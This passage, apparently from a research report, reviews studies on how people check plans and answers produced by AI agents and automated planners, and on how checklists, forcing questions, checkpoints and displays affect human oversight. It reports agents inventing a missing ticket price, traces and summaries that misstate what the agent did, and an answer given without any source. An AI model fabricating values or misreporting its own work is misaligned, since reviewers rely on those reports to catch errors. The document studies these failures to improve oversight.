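Every plan from the conventional planner was sound, so people must have wrongly rejected about 12% of them. If they rejected the language model's sound plans at the same rate, they caught about 64% of its flawed ones. That is a low rate, given that the gripper task has only a few simple rules, people could check each plan in full, and they got a bonus for accuracy.

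Explanations had a statistically significant benefit (p = 0.020), but the researchers wrote them and included the correct verdict in each one. For example, an explanation might say that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 to room 1. People who saw an explanation therefore read the right answer before giving their own. The result shows that people mostly believe a correct checker, though they still misjudged about one plan in eight. It doesn't show that a language model's own explanation would help, because that explanation might sound as confident for a flawed plan as for a sound one.

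With refinement, people chose a step and the model rewrote the plan from there. The new plan wasn't necessarily better, because the same model wrote it. Trust was higher and judgements were less accurate than with the plain language model, but neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the plan and so checked it less critically. The data are consistent with that idea but don't establish it. The same could happen in the laboratory, where a reviewer who has just had the centrifuge clash corrected may feel that the schedule has now been checked.

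### Coordinators who corrected the planner

People don't always accept plans without checking them. In *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues tested a planning program in an outdoor game about a radioactive leak. Players on foot had to carry targets to safety before a spreading cloud reached them. Each target needed two people with the right roles. Fuel, for example, needed a soldier and a transporter. The planner used an optimising algorithm, not a language model, to decide which pair should collect which target.

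In one trial, the planner sent its assignments straight to the players' phones, while coordinators at headquarters watched and could step in. In the other, the assignments went to headquarters first, where the coordinators could check and edit them before approval. These coordinators inspected and corrected the plans, and worked successfully with the planner in most cases. Fischer and colleagues conclude that giving people this stronger role may be better when unforeseen problems are likely.

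Several features of the game probably encouraged checking. Approving plans was a central part of the coordinators' job, whereas the people in the 1993 simulator had to watch the automation on top of other work. Each assignment was short, with just two people, a target and a safe zone, and a coordinator could judge it against a live map and change it without starting again. Coordinators also had reason to expect flaws, since the planner's model couldn't include everything that happened on the ground, such as a blocked road or a tired player.

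The researchers analysed video and game records to understand how people worked together. They didn't plant errors or measure hit rates, so the trial can't show how many bad assignments the coordinators missed or whether every correction was an improvement. It does show that people may keep checking a planner's work when checking is quick and they can act on what they find.

### What a cheaper check can fix

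A quicker check helps most when people skip checking because it isn't worth the time. Assume that a missed clash wastes 60 minutes and that checking raises the chance of catching it by 70 percentage points. A ten-second look at the chart with a row per machine then saves time on average even if only 0.4% of plans contain a clash, as long as it causes few false alarms. A one-minute search through a list saves time only if at least 2.4% do.

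Making checks faster also makes mistaken beliefs less harmful. A reviewer who thinks that 1% of plans are flawed, when the real figure is 5%, will skip a worthwhile one-minute check but still do a ten-second one. The shorter check makes up for some complacency without changing what the reviewer believes about the system.

Saving time is less useful if the check still produces many false alarms. In the example with 20 flawed plans in 1,000, suppose a better display raised the hit rate to 0.90 and cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01. The reviewer would reject 18 flawed plans and about ten sound ones, so most objections would be right. A display can plausibly achieve these rates when the flaw is a double-booked machine, but no experiment described here has shown an improvement that large for plans in general.

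Making plans easier to check helps less when reviewers' attention has drifted to another task, because they aren't deciding whether to check. Requiring them to answer a question before approving the plan might bring their attention back. The pilots on the San Antonio flight had a different problem. They had already made the effort to look at other routes, and needed help comparing the storms on one route with the turbulence on the other.

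A quicker check also doesn't help when the reviewer lacks the relevant fact, such as the scanner room's closing time. The check can't find the error, so g in the cost-benefit formula is zero and the check isn't worth any time.

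## Making requirements and assumptions explicit

The hardest errors to find involve requirements that no layout shows because nobody has put them into the display, such as the scanner room's closing time. An AI agent's unstated choices cause a similar problem. For example, the finished schedule shows Ana preparing both batches together, but not that she could have prepared them separately.

Experiments published in 2026 tested two remedies: listing the requirements and assumptions next to the plan, and making the reviewer answer a question about them before approving it.

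### What the agent did and what must be true

Agents usually account for their work with a trace of what they did. For the laboratory schedule, a short one might read:

1. Read the request to prepare, spin and scan two batches.
2. Looked up the equipment register and found one centrifuge and one scanner.
3. Allowed an hour for each job.
4. Had Ana prepare both batches, then gave batch 1 to her and batch 2 to Ben.
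5. Put the calibration before the first scan.
6. Confirmed that neither person has two jobs at once.

Every line of the trace is true, but the schedule still has two faults. To catch the centrifuge clash, a reader has to notice that step 6 covers people but not machines. The second fault involves the closing time, and the trace contains no clue to when that is.

The alternative is to list what must be true of any acceptable schedule, whatever steps the agent took:

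| Requirement | Status |
|---|---|
| Each person does one job at a time | Met |
| Each machine does one job at a time | Not met: both batches need the centrifuge from 10:30 to 11:00 |
| Each batch goes through preparation, centrifuge and scanner in order | Met |
| Someone calibrates the scanner before the first scan | Met |
| Every room is open when someone needs it | Unknown: no opening hours found |

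Below the table would come the agent's assumptions:

- The scanner room stays open until at least 13:00.
- Ben knows how to run the scanner.
- An hour in the centrifuge includes the time to load it.
- Carrying samples to the scanner takes no time.
- Ana has to prepare both batches together.

This format follows *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). People can often write requirements before the agent starts, but many assumptions arise only when the agent reaches a choice nobody foresaw. The "unknown" status distinguishes requirements the agent couldn't check from those the plan breaks. The display helps people notice a problem with the closing time only if whoever writes it thinks of opening hours.

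Even a careful user can't list every requirement in advance. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that several people changed what they wanted after seeing a result. One person who had asked for all of a website's tuna appetisers got five of the six and decided that was probably good enough.

### Silent choices in a ticket-price task

The three studies used Magentic-UI, a system from Microsoft Research in which an agent browses the web and the user can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

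In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family with children aged five and two would save on four visits in a year to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The most common fault, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. These figures describe people and agent working together, so they aren't hit rates.

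Other choices the agent made without saying so changed the answer, but the researchers accepted its defaults unless a participant had asked for something else. Ticket prices varied by day, and three people noticed. One wanted to use the average price, another the highest, and the third the weekend price. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

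When the agent looked up prices for the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently made the opposite assumption about where the family lived. The museum shows all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website makes residents tick a box, so the agent's assumption seems to have depended on how each website was built. A user who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect this.

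Reading the trace didn't always help. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The trace recorded three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter summaries of it:

- **Flowchart:** boxes for the agent's main actions, joined by arrows.
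- **Citations:** a paragraph that justified the answer, with links from its phrases to screenshots.
- **Requirements and assumptions:** a checklist like the one for the laboratory, also linked to screenshots.

Each person judged three finished answers, two wrong and one right, with each summary, and could open the full trace at any time. They could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as correct for some tasks.

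| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 525 seconds |

People did best with the checklist on both wrong and right answers, so it didn't simply make them more suspicious. They also took about a third longer with it. Some of the extra time probably went on the full trace, which people consulted eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. One participant complained that the checklist broke up the context.

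The result is suggestive at best. Each summary came with its own tasks, and the comparison of wrong answers rests on only two tasks per summary, so one unusually hard task could explain a gap of six judgements. The researchers also made the summaries by hand, and automatically generated ones might do worse. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

The flowchart did poorly, but the graph in the mathematics experiment had the highest scores. The graph contained the quantities and operations themselves, so a wrong step was visible. The flowchart showed the agent's actions, and a box for opening a staff directory looks the same whether or not the agent read the right entry.

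### How a reasonable process persuaded people

Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another believed an answer because the steps seemed logical.

This reasoning has some merit, because an agent with a bad method will probably get a bad answer. One participant rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But a good method is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. The agent can visit the right website, look for the right price, fail to find it and make one up. Readers can't see this kind of error in a summary that leaves out the details of each step.

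The presence of evidence could also mislead people. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they saw a screenshot for each criterion they could think of. They had checked that supporting material existed, but sometimes hadn't looked at all of it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that a record of the agent's actions omits sources the agent never consulted. One participant said citations keep users on the agent's path, so they can't validate the answer against other sources.

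### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick meant that a requirement was met, a yellow question mark that its status was unknown, and a red cross that it was contradicted.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half the answers were wrong. People could use a browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The agent now ran on GPT-5.

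| | Original trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The counts in the first two rows, derived from the paper's averages, show that the hit rate didn't change. The whole improvement came from two fewer false alarms.

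Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
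| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide. The saving in time could be zero, and the increase in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

If that increase is real, people using the combined interface could not use their confidence to judge when to recheck an answer, because their ratings were almost the same whether they had accepted a right answer or a wrong one. With the original trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, so a low rating was a reason to look again.

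The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers placed them according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. One participant said a tick looks "100% confident". Another judged the answer by whether the process seemed reasonable, accepting it because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. People also tended to check the easy things, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

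Letting participants use a browser freely may have hidden some of the interface's benefit, because many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Asking about assumptions before approval

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes the user think about something before going on. It is harder to skip than a checklist, which a reviewer can skim. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace its use with AI to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. In that experiment, forcing functions reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

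Earlier experiments mostly concerned single recommendations. Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on plans, with 214 people and five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan and a draft based on it, both written by GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated.

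People first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- **No questions** (60 people): they clicked a button to proceed.
- **Assumptions** (45 people): they picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either by selecting from a short list or by writing their own answer.
- **What-if** (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
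- **Both** (59 people): they answered the assumption question and then the what-if question.

They then rated the work again and wrote comments on it. The researchers counted overreliance when someone's comments accepted a flawed plan or draft.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but modest (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0, for no association, to 1). No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the one between assumption questions and no questions. The study therefore supports assumption questions more clearly over what-if questions than over no questions.

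| Comparison | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance: assumptions and what-if | Lower with assumptions (p = 0.008) | V = 0.19 |
| Accuracy of comments: assumptions and what-if | Higher with assumptions (p = 0.04) | V = 0.12 |
| Changed their first rating: assumptions and no questions | More often with assumptions (p = 0.03) | V = 0.12 |
| Mental demand of the questions: assumptions and both | Lower with assumptions (p = 0.01) | r = 0.12 |
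| Helpfulness: both and assumptions | Higher with both (p = 0.0001) | r = 0.17 |
| Helpfulness: both and what-if | Higher with both (p = 0.01) | r = 0.10 |

Overall task workload didn't differ significantly between the groups. Asking both questions brought no measurable gain over asking one, although people rated the pair most helpful. The paper's abstract reports that what-if questions seemed more helpful than assumption questions, but that difference wasn't significant.

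A second analysis in the same paper reverses the order of accuracy in the main results. The tests of overreliance and accuracy treat a person's judgements on several tasks as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The second analysis therefore uses a model that adjusts for repeated judgements and for differences between people. It estimates accuracy at 33% for assumption questions, 42% for both kinds together, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if questions.

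The model also reverses the order of the tasks, estimating higher accuracy on those with planted errors, probably because it predicts wrong judgements instead of right ones. If so, its results would favour assumption questions, even over no questions. But the paper doesn't identify such a mistake, and its two tests comparing assumption questions with no questions give conflicting results (p = 0.002 and p = 0.33). The benefit of assumption questions is therefore plausible but uncertain.

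Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might work. Some went straight to the draft and read the plan only after being asked a question. One skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, but after the assumption question went back to a particular step and realised the AI seemed to have assumed access to information it didn't have.

People answering the what-if questions had to imagine a change without seeing its effects. In the laboratory, a reviewer would have to work out what happens if the second spin starts half an hour later. A reviewer who could drag the spin to its new time would see what happens. The weak finding for imagined what-ifs is therefore not evidence against displays that let people try changes. If anything, it suggests that working out the consequences mentally takes too much effort.

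### Warnings, required checks and optional checks

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* distinguishes between being told to check a chatbot's answer and actually checking it. In the experiment, 477 people asked an AI assistant a health question, and it gave them false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people saw only the answer, and others also saw a small warning icon. The rest had a button for checking the answer against evidence. Some of them had to click it before continuing, while others could ignore it.

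In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that the warning icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it. A more conversational style made people more likely to believe the answer, even when it was as implausible as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

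People who choose to check may already be doubtful. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that people using AI-powered search were more likely to verify information they were sceptical of, and that prompts to verify didn't make them more likely to do so. The required button avoids this selection problem because everyone who had it clicked it. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, Trattner (2026) describes trust as falling in both groups that had a button.

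Every answer in Liao and Sundar's experiment was false, so trust could have fallen because people became more sceptical of all answers, not because they got better at telling true ones from false ones. The buttons offered evidence as well as interrupting people, so the experiment doesn't show that a pause alone would work. Trattner adds that it isn't always better for users to do more, since checking takes time and some tasks are worth handing over entirely.

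### When to ask

All these checks came after the AI had finished. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) ask when an agent should stop during a task to seek confirmation. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants usually checked whether the result looked right, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from there.

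Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the expected time for this routine. For each possible next checkpoint, the expected time is

time to confirm + P(no error) × time for the rest of the task + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find and correct it, redo the steps from m to the checkpoint, and finish the task)

where Σ adds up the possible positions of the first error. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Suppose the second step is wrong. With a single check at the end, the agent has to redo nine steps, but with a check after step five, it redoes only four. More checkpoints reduce the work lost to an error and increase the time spent confirming. The software finds the best balance by working backwards from the end of the task.

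Zhou and colleagues tested the model's checkpoint schedule with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. Compared with a single check at the end, the checkpoints reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

The model assumes that a check reveals any error. People in the first study failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, though in two of these it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. Once someone confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, so later searches exclude any error they missed. A plan could therefore violate an unstated requirement and still pass every checkpoint.

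The best time to ask the user about a silent assumption is probably when the agent makes it. Participants in the web-agent study liked Magentic-UI's clarifying questions, and two suggested grouping them into one interruption. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice would burden users too much. An agent could ask only when the answer would change the result, as it did for the family's state of residence, and list its other assumptions at the end.

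### Whether the list or the question does the work

In the last of the web-agent studies, people got a list but didn't have to do anything with it, and they caught no more wrong answers than before. The what-if questions required thought, but they gave people little to think about because the researchers used the same template for every task. People did no better with them than with no questions. They did best with the assumption questions, which gave them something specific to consider and required a response. GPT-4o wrote a candidate assumption and a false alternative for each step, and people had to choose between them or supply their own.

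The most likely explanation is that the list gives people something specific to check and the question prompts them to check it, so neither helps much alone. This explanation rests on comparing studies with different tasks, participants and measures, and the only favourable result comes from the paper with the contradictory analysis. A direct test would give people the same plans with a list, a question, both or neither. It would also need enough sound plans to measure false alarms.

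A designer could turn the most important assumptions into questions that the reviewer can't answer just by agreeing. For example, instead of stating "The scanner room stays open until 13:00", the interface could ask "When does the scanner room close?" and provide an empty box for the answer. A reviewer who types 12:30 has found the error and entered the correct constraint. In the cost-benefit terms used earlier, the question makes the check worthwhile by giving it a chance of success.

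Such questions should be few, because each one takes time and asking two kinds of question brought no clear benefit. The closing time, one of the five assumptions on the laboratory's list, is worth asking about because a wrong guess would leave batch 2 unscanned. Whether Ben can run the scanner is worth asking the first time he appears on a schedule, but probably not every week.

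## When the display repeats the plan's mistake

Unless a reviewer adds a fact the software doesn't have, such as the scanner room's closing time, a display usually relies on the same records, rules and model output as the plan, so one mistake can appear in both.

### One mistake in two places

Suppose the laboratory's equipment register lists two centrifuges, but the second is away for repair. The AI system puts batch 1 in the first and batch 2 in the second. The chart with a row per machine, which made the original clash easy to see, now looks like this:

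| | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge 1 | Spin 1 (Ana) | Spin 1 (Ana) | |
| Centrifuge 2 | | Spin 2 (Ben) | Spin 2 (Ben) |

Nothing overlaps, and an automatic checker would find no violation. Ben will discover at 10:30 that the machine he needs isn't there.

The general argument runs as follows:

1. The reviewer judges the plan by looking at a display.
2. Software builds the display from data, from encoded rules or from a model's account of its own work.
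3. If the plan's error comes from the same data, rule or account, the display contains the error too.
4. The plan therefore looks sound, and the reviewer approves it.

Reviewers don't always depend on the display. Ana, for example, may have walked past the empty space where the second centrifuge used to stand. The argument applies better to a reviewer in another building who knows the laboratory only from the chart.

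A display can also draw on more than one source. In the air traffic experiment with false position data, people could check the broadcast positions against radar. But the difference between the sources has to be large enough to see. The Delft researchers calculated that a position error of 7.5 miles is not noticeable in the diagram when the aircraft are more than 50 miles apart.

A display that repeats the plan's mistake may still help someone notice it. The chart above has a row labeled "Centrifuge 2", which would surprise anyone who knows that the machine is away. A green tick next to "No machine is double-booked" would not alert the same person. The argument is therefore strongest for displays that show only a conclusion.

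### How many errors this can hide

Suppose 100 plans are flawed, and 30 of them rest on a requirement that the software misread and the display repeats. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors visible in the display finds 0.8 × 70 = 56 of the flawed plans, instead of the 80 they would find if all the errors were visible.

| Share of visible errors caught | Flawed plans found | Missed although visible | Missed because the display repeats the error |
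|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| 90% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | 30 |

A clearer layout or a more careful reviewer reduces only the third column. The figure of 30 is an illustration, not a measured rate. The real share is probably higher when one model writes the plan, the rules and the summary than when separate systems write them.

Experiments can miss this problem if they include only visible errors. This reviewer would have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% there, which gives a d′ of 2.1. At work, the reviewer would also reject about three of the 30 hidden cases by luck, because they reject one in ten of the plans that look sound. Their overall hit rate would be 59% and their d′ about 1.5.

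### Faulty sensors in process control

Control rooms had this problem long before language models existed. Vicente and Rasmussen worried that operators might keep trusting an ecological display when the readings behind it were unreliable. In a 2015 thesis on the Delft air traffic experiment, Bijsterbosch notes that a display showing how quantities depend on each other should help operators notice when the readings don't fit together. But operators may also confuse the state on the screen with the real one, because the display makes it so easy to see.

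The number of sensors partly determines which of these happens. Suppose water flows into a tank at 10 litres a minute and out at 6, so the tank gains 4 litres a minute, but a faulty level gauge shows a gain of only 1.

- If the outflow has its own sensor, the display shows 10 in, 6 out and 1 gained. These figures can't all be right.
- If the outflow has no sensor, the software may calculate it from the other two readings. The display then shows 10 in, 9 out and 1 gained. The figures agree, but two of them are wrong.

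In an experiment published in 2004, Reising and Sanderson tested how having fewer sensors affected people's ability to diagnose failures in a simulated pasteurising plant. People used either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They did best with the ecological display when the plant had a full set of sensors. Reducing the sensors to the minimum set worsened diagnosis more with the ecological display than with the diagram. Diagnosis was then slightly worse with the ecological display, but the difference was not significant.

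*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) distinguishes noticing a fault from identifying it. When software calculated quantities from distant sensors, people still detected faults and reasoned about them better with an ecological display than with a conventional display of the measured data, but they diagnosed the faults less accurately. A reviewer might similarly reject a schedule because something looks wrong, but then correct the wrong part.

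The arrangement of the readings matters too. Burns (2000), in *Putting it all together*, compared three ecological displays of a simulated power plant. One put related items close together on the screen, one showed them close together in time, and one did both. People detected faults fastest with the display that grouped items only in space, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the one that did both. According to the Delft researchers, that display showed how the data were related without containing more data.

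St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some sensors of a simulated heating and water system. At every noise level, people with an ecological display reached their targets faster than people with another kind of display. They also had fewer and shorter swings around the target. These results suggest that an ecological display helps people control a system despite noisy sensors, but they don't show whether anyone noticed the noise. Noise also makes a reading fluctuate, whereas a misread requirement stays the same every time the reviewer looks.

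People in these studies were best at identifying a fault when the display included measurements that didn't depend on the faulty one and made them easy to compare. For the laboratory schedule, a repair log could serve the same purpose as the outflow sensor. It would contradict the equipment register if the two records came from different people.

### When people ignore the backup

People may not use a second source of information even when it is on the screen. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure* (Youmans and Ohlsson, 2005), 181 students ran a simulated juice factory, mixing liquid from two tanks to produce as much juice as possible without overheating it. Colours and gauges both showed the temperatures. Each student practised with only one of the two, but the instructions explained that both gave the same information and told students to switch if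 they had trouble.

For some students, one source failed about halfway through each round and then showed both supply tanks as cool, whatever their real temperature. The table shows the share of students who produced enough juice without overheating it.

| Practised with | Source that failed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Colours | 6% | 16% | 36% |
| Colours | Gauges | 60% | 73% | 70% |
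| Gauges | Gauges | 23% | 40% | 50% |
| Gauges | Colours | 70% | 67% | 70% |

When neither source failed, 66% of students succeeded in the first round. Students did much worse when the source they had practised with failed, even though the correct temperatures were on the same screen. The difference was statistically significant in every round except the last round for students who had practised with gauges.

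A second experiment timed 36 students' decisions. The students did not slow down after the failure, though they probably would have if they had stopped to work out what was wrong. Instead, those who had practised with the failing colours added less liquid per turn from one round to the next, which delayed the overheating but did not address its cause.

Practising with one source may have created the habit, so reviewers who see both sources from the start might do better. The students were also running a process rather than judging a plan. Still, the result is a reason to have software compare two sources and report any disagreement, instead of relying on the reviewer to notice it.

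### Evidence chosen by a language model

HANSEL, the tool that displays the web pages behind an agent's answer, gives people a mixture of raw and processed evidence. The pages are live, but a language model chooses them after reading the question, the answer and the agent's trace. Zhang and colleagues tested its choices on 96 tasks in which agents had visited 497 pages. Two researchers had marked 211 of those pages as necessary for tracing or checking the answer. HANSEL selected 227 pages, with these results:

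- **Precision**, the share of selected pages that were necessary, was 80.2%, or about 182 of 227.
- **Recall**, the share of necessary pages that HANSEL selected, was 86.3%, or about 182 of 211.

HANSEL therefore left out about 29 necessary pages, which could affect up to 29 of the 96 tasks. It also included about 45 unnecessary ones, which may waste the user's time.

The recall figure covers only pages that the agent visited. If an agent looking for the cheapest apartment never opened the right listing, HANSEL can't select it, and the omission doesn't count as a miss. The model was also instructed to discard abandoned plans and follow the reasoning that led to the answer. This keeps the evidence short, but it could remove a page that pointed to a different answer.

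HANSEL also highlights passages within pages. The researchers judged 446 of 532 passages (83.8%) to be visible on the page and relevant to the answer. Some of the invalid passages came from the model's own reasoning instead of the page. A user looking at the live page might notice that such a passage isn't there, but a written summary could present it as fact.

### Summaries that misreport the work

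Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which language models' explanations did not accurately reflect how the models had reached their output, including studies of highly capable models. In their example, a summary describes how an agent found a product meeting every condition, when the agent had failed to apply the right filters and missed a suitable product. Comparing the summary with the answer would not expose the error, because the two agree, so the user has to check what the agent did.

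An accurate summary can also repeat a mistake. Suppose the agent looks up the opening hours of the wrong scanner room, which closes at 14:00, and reports that it checked the hours and that the schedule fits within them. The report describes the agent's work correctly, but the schedule runs past the correct room's closing time. A link to the page the agent used would help only if the reviewer noticed the room number.

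### Rules that change in translation

Software can also misread a rule when it turns ordinary language into a formal test. Suppose someone tells the AI system, "Scans have to be done by 12:30." They mean

end of each scan ≤ 12:30

but the system stores

start of each scan ≤ 12:30

The last scan runs from 12:00 to 13:00, so it satisfies the stored rule but violates the intended one. If the planner and the checker both use the stored rule, the planner can schedule this scan and the checker will approve it.

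The smaller models that Sharma and Sharma tested made similar mistakes when they wrote solver code. In VeriPlan, the user confirms each rule in English, but this check can fail if the English is as ambiguous as the original. "Scans happen by 12:30" could describe either formula, so a user might confirm the wrong one.

A concrete example would make the difference clearer. The software could display the question, "Would a scan from 12:00 to 13:00 be acceptable?" The user would say no, and the software could correct the rule. To choose a useful example, though, the software has to detect that the sentence has another possible meaning.

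### Giving the reviewer an independent source

One remedy is to build the display from the original request instead of from the plan or its stored rules. The reviewer would see "Scans have to be done by 12:30" next to "Last scan ends at 13:00", and could find the conflict without relying on the translation. But someone has to make this comparison for every requirement, and the display still can't expose a false entry in the equipment register or a requirement that the request never mentioned. The mathematics experiment offers some indirect support. The formats that put the problem next to the solution did better than plain text, though they also differed from it in other ways.

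Researchers have tested showing raw sources next to processed ones more directly, with mixed results. Clearer links to the radar positions helped people diagnose faults in complex air traffic. But HANSEL's live pages didn't significantly improve accuracy, and the juice-factory students often didn't use the second source. Extra sources also take up space and attention, so it may be better to show the raw record only when it disagrees with the processed one.

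Alternatively, a second model or a person could interpret the request without seeing the first interpretation, and software could then compare the two sets of rules. Suppose this makes half of the 30 hidden errors in the worked case visible. The reviewer would find 0.8 × (70 + 15) = 68 flawed plans instead of 56. To find as many with only a better layout, the reviewer would have to catch 97% of the errors that were already visible.

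These figures are calculated, not measured in an experiment with reviewers, and they hold only if the second reading is independent. Two copies of the same model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, just as two pilots who set their speed bugs from the same wrong card will agree. The second reading will also contain mistakes. If it got a requirement wrong in 5% of 900 sound plans reviewed alongside the 100 flawed ones, the reviewer would have to check 45 false alarms to find 15 hidden errors.

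The display can also mark what nobody has checked. For the laboratory, it might mark the second centrifuge as listed in the register but not confirmed as available. HANSEL can reveal such a gap when it has no pages to show. In one task, an agent asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar nearest to a museum in Philadelphia answered from its own "domain knowledge" instead of a web page. An empty evidence display would warn the user that the answer had no visible support.

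Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the agent trace with a checklist that used question marks for requirements of unknown status. The checklist didn't help people catch more wrong answers, but the study didn't test the question marks separately. Reviewers would probably start ignoring question marks if there were too many, which could happen because almost every fact in a plan is unconfirmed in some sense.

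Software could limit the marks to facts that would change the plan if they were false. To find them, it could remove each machine from the register in turn and check whether the schedule still works. Removing the second centrifuge makes the schedule impossible, so someone should confirm that the machine is there. The display doesn't need to mark a machine that no job uses, since the schedule works without it.
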